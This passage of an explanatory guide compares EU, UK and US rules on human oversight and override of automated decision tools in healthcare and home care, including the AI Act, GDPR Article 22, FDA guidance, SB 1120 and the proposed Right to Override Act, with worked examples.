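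3. **Find out who relies on it.** The same advice can fall under different rules depending on whether it goes to a doctor, a patient, an insurer or a public authority.

4. **Check whether it decides alone.** Follow a real case from start to finish and find the last person who could have changed the outcome.

5. **Establish where it operates.** The location of the people it affects usually matters more than that of the company's head office. The EU's AI Act, for example, also covers companies outside the EU that sell systems there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

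6. **Sort the rules by status and date.** A bill imposes no duties, and guidance usually explains a duty without creating one.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Law, in application since May 2018 |
| EU: human oversight under the AI Act | Law, but it applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU: guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk | Draft guidance, published in May 2026 |
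| UK: Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | Law, in force since February 2026 |
| US: FDA guidance on decision-support software | Final but non-binding guidance on a binding statute |
| US: Medicare Advantage coverage rules | Binding regulations, in effect since January 2024 |
| California: SB 1120 | Law, in force since January 2025 |
| US: Right to Override Act | Bill, not law |

### Which care systems the EU AI Act covers

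The AI Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

One way an AI system can count as high-risk is through product safety law. This applies if the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale. The regulated products include medical devices and diagnostic tests, according to Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation in healthcare*. Software that reads X-rays or adjusts insulin will usually qualify.

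The other route is a list of sensitive uses. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes one as evaluating, on behalf of public authorities, whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* adds the triage of emergency patients.

The European Commission gives a local authority's allocation of home-care hours as an example of a high-risk use. The classification depends on the system's purpose, so a supplier can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. The law requires human oversight as one of the safeguards for high-risk systems.

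Some minor tasks are exempt. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can qualify, as can software that summarises medical reports for a handler who must still review the relevant information. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about that applicant's eligibility is high-risk, because its answers could influence the decision. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as health, is never exempt. Home-care scoring tools almost always do this.

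Different rules may apply to care robots. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, removed machinery from the products to which the oversight rules apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those rules would therefore set the legal requirements for human control of a lifting robot that is a machine but not a medical device.

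### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have a design that lets people oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
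- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act requires these five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a buyer cannot assume that every product will fully provide them all. It requires two people to confirm certain face-recognition matches before anyone acts on them, with exceptions for policing and border control. It does not require the same check for automated decisions about insulin doses or cuts to home care.

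The *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, must build in the controls or specify what the *deployer* should do. The deployer is the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, care home or council. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

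People affected by a listed use, such as the allocation of home care, must be told that the system is involved. Article 86 also entitles them to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly harms their interests, for example by cutting their home-care hours. This right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so someone whose insulin pump gave them the wrong dose could not use it.

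A deployer can also become a provider. For example, a council that adapts a general chatbot to rank requests for home care could take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. The original supplier must normally share technical documents and known ways the system fails. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, so the council should read the supplier's terms first.

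### The new dates, and the systems they miss

The oversight rules were due to apply to listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A provider can comply without following a standard, but a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply.

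Systems already in use get more favourable treatment. If a private hospital installs a diagnostic tool before August 2028 and nobody significantly changes its design afterwards, the high-risk rules may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A council that starts using a home-care scoring tool now could therefore have more than three and a half years before the Act requires that someone be able to override it.

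Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The separate duty to give overseers the necessary training will still apply to high-risk systems.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision about how much home care someone receives would normally qualify.

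Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, an organisation can use health data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest set out in law, and it must have suitable safeguards. Consent is a poor basis for allocating care, because people who need help with basic tasks such as dressing are hardly free to refuse. A public authority will therefore usually need a law that permits the automated decision.

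Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision counts as solely automated if officials routinely apply a score without any real influence on the result. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An Australian delegate who is not allowed to change a funding level would probably fail this test.

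The EU's highest court extended the protection in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By similar reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a company that scores care applicants, even if a council employee issues the decision letter. In February 2025 the court ruled that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

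If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. If it is based on a specific law, that law must provide suitable safeguards, which may differ from these rights. The rights mostly lead to a review after the decision, not an override before it takes effect. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request, or up to three months in complex cases. Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so someone could go without morning help throughout that period.

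In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so anyone relying on its exact terms should check whether they have changed.

### How the UK rules differ

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which allow organisations to automate a wider range of significant decisions if they provide safeguards.

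The change is smaller in care than in most other fields because the stricter rules still apply to health data. An organisation may use such data in a solely automated significant decision only if the person gives explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A council that scores someone's mobility and memory, for example, has to meet one of these conditions.

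UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. This could give organisations more certainty, but a future government could also use it to accept fairly superficial checks without passing a new Act.

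The UK's safeguards are broader than the EU's in one respect, because they generally apply to significant, solely automated decisions whatever their legal basis. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, this intervention usually comes after the decision.

The UK has no general equivalent of the EU AI Act. Medical device law covers the safety of a pump or diagnostic program, but no single statute requires a council's scoring tool to have an override. A British supplier that sells the same tool in Ireland will have to meet the EU rules.

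### When American law treats decision support as a device

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, and a 2016 statute excludes some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exclusion:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
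2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software has to meet all four conditions. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what information it needs and, in plain language, how they built and tested it. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. The better message about Mrs Ellis's lorazepam does this by including the fact that nobody knows why she gets up. But software that proposes a sedative dose from a bed sensor would probably fail the first condition, even if its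 message is clear.

The FDA does not consider the fourth condition met if a decision is critical and urgent, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. For example, the FDA would regulate software as a device if it used ordinary medical information to predict a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours, but it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that uses the same information to estimate a patient's future risk of these events. The boundary is still unclear because the FDA did not define "time critical", as Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out.

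Software that gives recommendations to patients or family caregivers also counts as a device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules when the risk is low. A family caregiver cannot be expected to check the reasoning behind a dose as a pharmacist could.

The guidance helps to decide whether the FDA will regulate the software, but it gives professionals no right to override decisions. A developer can meet the fourth condition with a clear explanation even if a hospital then gives its doctors only ten seconds to read it. An explanation may also mislead doctors who have more time, as the experiments on explanations show.

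In the EU, adding a human reviewer does not stop a home-care tool from being classed as high-risk, but in the US, a doctor's ability to review a recommendation can help take the software out of device regulation. The FDA will not have examined such software, so it is more important to test whether doctors catch its errors.

### Human decisions about insurance coverage

California's SB 1120, known as the Physicians Make Decisions Act, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

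The law also prohibits a tool from relying solely on data about groups of patients, and lets state regulators inspect the tool. Software can still approve a request without a physician. Requiring a physician's review only for denials is sensible, because a patient whose request is approved quickly has little reason to want one.

Medicare Advantage plans, such as UnitedHealth's, must follow similar federal rules. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review the case. The plan must consider the patient's history, physicians' recommendations and the clinical notes.

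In February 2024 the federal Medicare agency told plans that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending payment. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that it used nH Predict in a way close to what the agency ruled out. The agency later proposed further rules on AI in these plans but did not adopt them in its April 2025 regulations.

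The government's own Medicare programme has begun to use similar technology. In a pilot that started in six states in January 2026, companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies earn a share of the savings, so they have a financial reason to favour refusals.

None of these rules sets a minimum time for the human review. A physician who decides 40 refusals an hour has 90 seconds for each, including the time to open the file.

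### The Right to Override Act

The American rules above do not give doctors and nurses a general right to disagree with software at work. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a bill to create one, the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), on 9 October 2025. The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the output of a decision-support system. This definition covers rejecting a recommendation, but it does not clearly cover stopping a pump or taking control of a robot.

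The bill's other definitions are broad. Decision-support systems include those based on clinical guidelines as well as those that learn from data, so many ordinary drug alerts would count. Employers include hospitals, health plans and public bodies. The professionals covered are those whose work normally requires a licence, registration or certificate. A certified home health aide would qualify, but an unlicensed care worker who answers bed alarms probably would not.

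Employers would need a policy ensuring that software does not replace professionals' independent judgement. The policy would have to let professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Professionals would also need a way to report outputs that are wrong or biased.

Employers would have to tell staff which systems they use and train them to use and override those systems. The training would have to cover when an override is appropriate, how the developer built the system, and where it may be limited or biased.

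Each employer would need a joint committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including representatives of any union. It would meet at least every three months, advise on policy and suggest improvements. The employer would have to review the suggestions but would not have to adopt them.

The policy would have to prohibit sharing data that show how often an identifiable professional follows or rejects the software, except to tell a patient about a decision in their care or for legal proceedings. Employers could still study how the software performs.

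**Retaliation.** The bill would bar employers from dismissing, disciplining or demoting someone, or giving them a worse schedule or appraisal, because of an override that followed the policy. It would also protect people who complain or help with an investigation. It would not protect anyone from a malpractice claim over an override.

Two federal departments would enforce the bill. The Department of Health and Human Services would handle complaints about policies, training and committees, and could impose fines. The Department of Labor would handle retaliation, with fines of up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. Workers could also sue over retaliation. If an employer punished a worker for an override, a court could award $5,000 to $20,000 in statutory damages as well as compensation for actual losses. State attorneys general could bring cases too.

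Workers could not use this right to sue over an override policy that their employer had adopted but did not follow. If a hospital never punished a nurse but gave her no time to override automated decisions, she would probably have no claim of her own under the bill, though she could complain to the health department.

### Arguments for and against the bill

MeriTalk reported that Senator Markey told a Senate hearing about nurses who could not override software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away". Adam Hart's argument over intravenous fluids suggests that this kind of problem is real. National Nurses United, the AFT and the Communications Workers of America endorsed the bill, according to *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), published by Markey's office. The safety argument is not wrong just because these unions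 also want to prevent employers from using AI to replace staff.

The bill could also protect harmful decisions. A right to override makes it easier to reject good advice as well as bad, and some physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study kept wrong answers when the AI was right. Malpractice claims would remain possible, which reduces this risk, but a cautious doctor may therefore still feel safer agreeing with the software.

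Hard stops are also difficult to judge under the bill. The block in the Pennsylvania trial usually required a call to the pharmacy, and it is unclear under the bill whether a phone call is a "timely" way to override. If a call does not count as timely, hospitals might have to weaken some useful blocks, but accepting calls may do little for the nurse whose supervisor is three floors away. A sensible regulation could let hospitals require a second person's permission for a short list of dangerous orders, provided that someone answers within a set time.

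The limits on data could also have mixed effects. They would make it harder to rank nurses by how often they disagree with software. But the definition seems broad enough to include the results of tests with planted errors, and the bill does not state whether a trainer or safety team could see an individual's results. Someone needs to know that a pharmacist missed most of the planted errors in order to help them.

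Small employers are not exempt, so a dental practice with four staff and software that flags possible cavities might need a committee that meets quarterly. Simpler rules for small practices would lose little, since the staff can discuss the software informally.

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Markey introduced it. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) shows no later step. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though a senator could reintroduce it.

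### The rules compared

| Rule | Who may intervene | Before or after effect | Explanation due | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Staff whom the deployer assigns | Before or during; staff may also reverse an output | To staff, enough to interpret the output; to people affected by listed uses, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | People whose health, safety or rights are at risk |
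| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Someone at the organisation that made the decision | Usually after | Meaningful information about the logic used | The person the decision is about |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same | Usually after | Information about the decision, and the logic used | The person the decision is about |
| FDA guidance | The professional who receives the recommendation, though the guidance creates no right to do so | Before | To the professional, the basis of the recommendation | Patients, indirectly |
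| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent professional | Before a refusal, delay or change | Clinical reasons for a refusal | Members of the health plans it covers |
| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise | Before a refusal | Specific reasons for a refusal | Members of those plans |
| Right to Override Act (bill) | The professional using the software | Before, if the override is timely | Training and information for staff; none for patients | Professionals directly, patients indirectly |

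### A sepsis alert in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys software that watches patients' vital signs, warns of possible sepsis and recommends intravenous fluids.

In the EU, the software would probably be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, so if it is new, the AI Act's oversight rules would apply to it from August 2028. The provider would need to let trained staff disregard an alert. The hospital would need to give them the authority to do so, which would be hard to reconcile with a protocol that starts fluids after every alert. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not apply if a nurse or doctor made a real decision about the fluids. If staff had to follow every alert, the hospital could no longer be confident that Article 22 did not apply.

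A British hospital would face much the same question about meaningful involvement. It would also have to follow medical device law, but not the EU's detailed oversight duties.

In the US, the software would very likely count as a medical device, because it analyses patterns in vital signs and sepsis is urgent. A supplier could not avoid this by making the software display its reasons more clearly. Neither SB 1120 nor the Medicare Advantage rules would govern the alert, because it does not decide what an insurer pays for. If the Right to Override Act became law, it would probably protect a nurse like Hart who withheld the fluids, as long as he acted within his professional role and the hospital's policy.

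### A score that sets home-care hours

Suppose a city council uses a questionnaire and an algorithm to give a woman with multiple sclerosis 12 hours of help a week. Her assessor thinks she needs 18 but cannot change the result.

If the city is in the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, because the assessor has no influence on a decision that matters greatly to the woman. The council needs a law that permits it to use her health data this way, with suitable safeguards. The AI Act will also require human oversight, from December 2027 for a new tool or by August 2030 for one already in use. Letting the assessor explain the result but not change it would probably not satisfy the GDPR or the AI Act.

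In the UK, the decision would also count as solely automated. The woman could ask a person to intervene and could contest the 12 hours, but the law would not give the assessor the power to override the decision. To avoid the rules on automated decisions, the council would have to give the assessor real influence over the hours, not just ask her to sign the letter.

In the United States, the woman's protection would depend on who runs the programme. The FDA's guidance would probably be irrelevant, since the score is used to allocate a service, not to diagnose or treat her. SB 1120 would apply if a Californian health plan refused the extra hours as medically unnecessary, but not if a county allocated the help itself. She might still have a constitutional claim like the one that succeeded in Idaho. The Right to Override Act might protect a registered nurse who assessed her, but probably not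 an unlicensed assessor doing the same job.

### What a formal right leaves unprovided

The AI Act requires deployers to give human overseers "necessary support" but leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A council could appoint an overseer, give her a day's training and record her name, yet still assign her 120 cases a day. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that organisations often point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. The chart identifies who is responsible but does not show whether that person has enough time for each case.

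A right to stop a system also does not guarantee that users can stop it in practice. The stop button may be three menus deep, or restricted to an administrator who works only office hours. Before signing a contract, a buyer should ask the supplier to demonstrate an override with an ordinary user's login. The contract should state the longest acceptable delay in stopping the system.

The person receiving care also needs practical help to contest a decision. Someone with the right to contest their care hours may be unable to hold a pen or wait a month for an answer. The notice should give the phone number of someone who can change the decision, and existing care should continue in the meantime. Most of the rules in the table do not require these measures, so the council has to include them in its own policy and pay for them.
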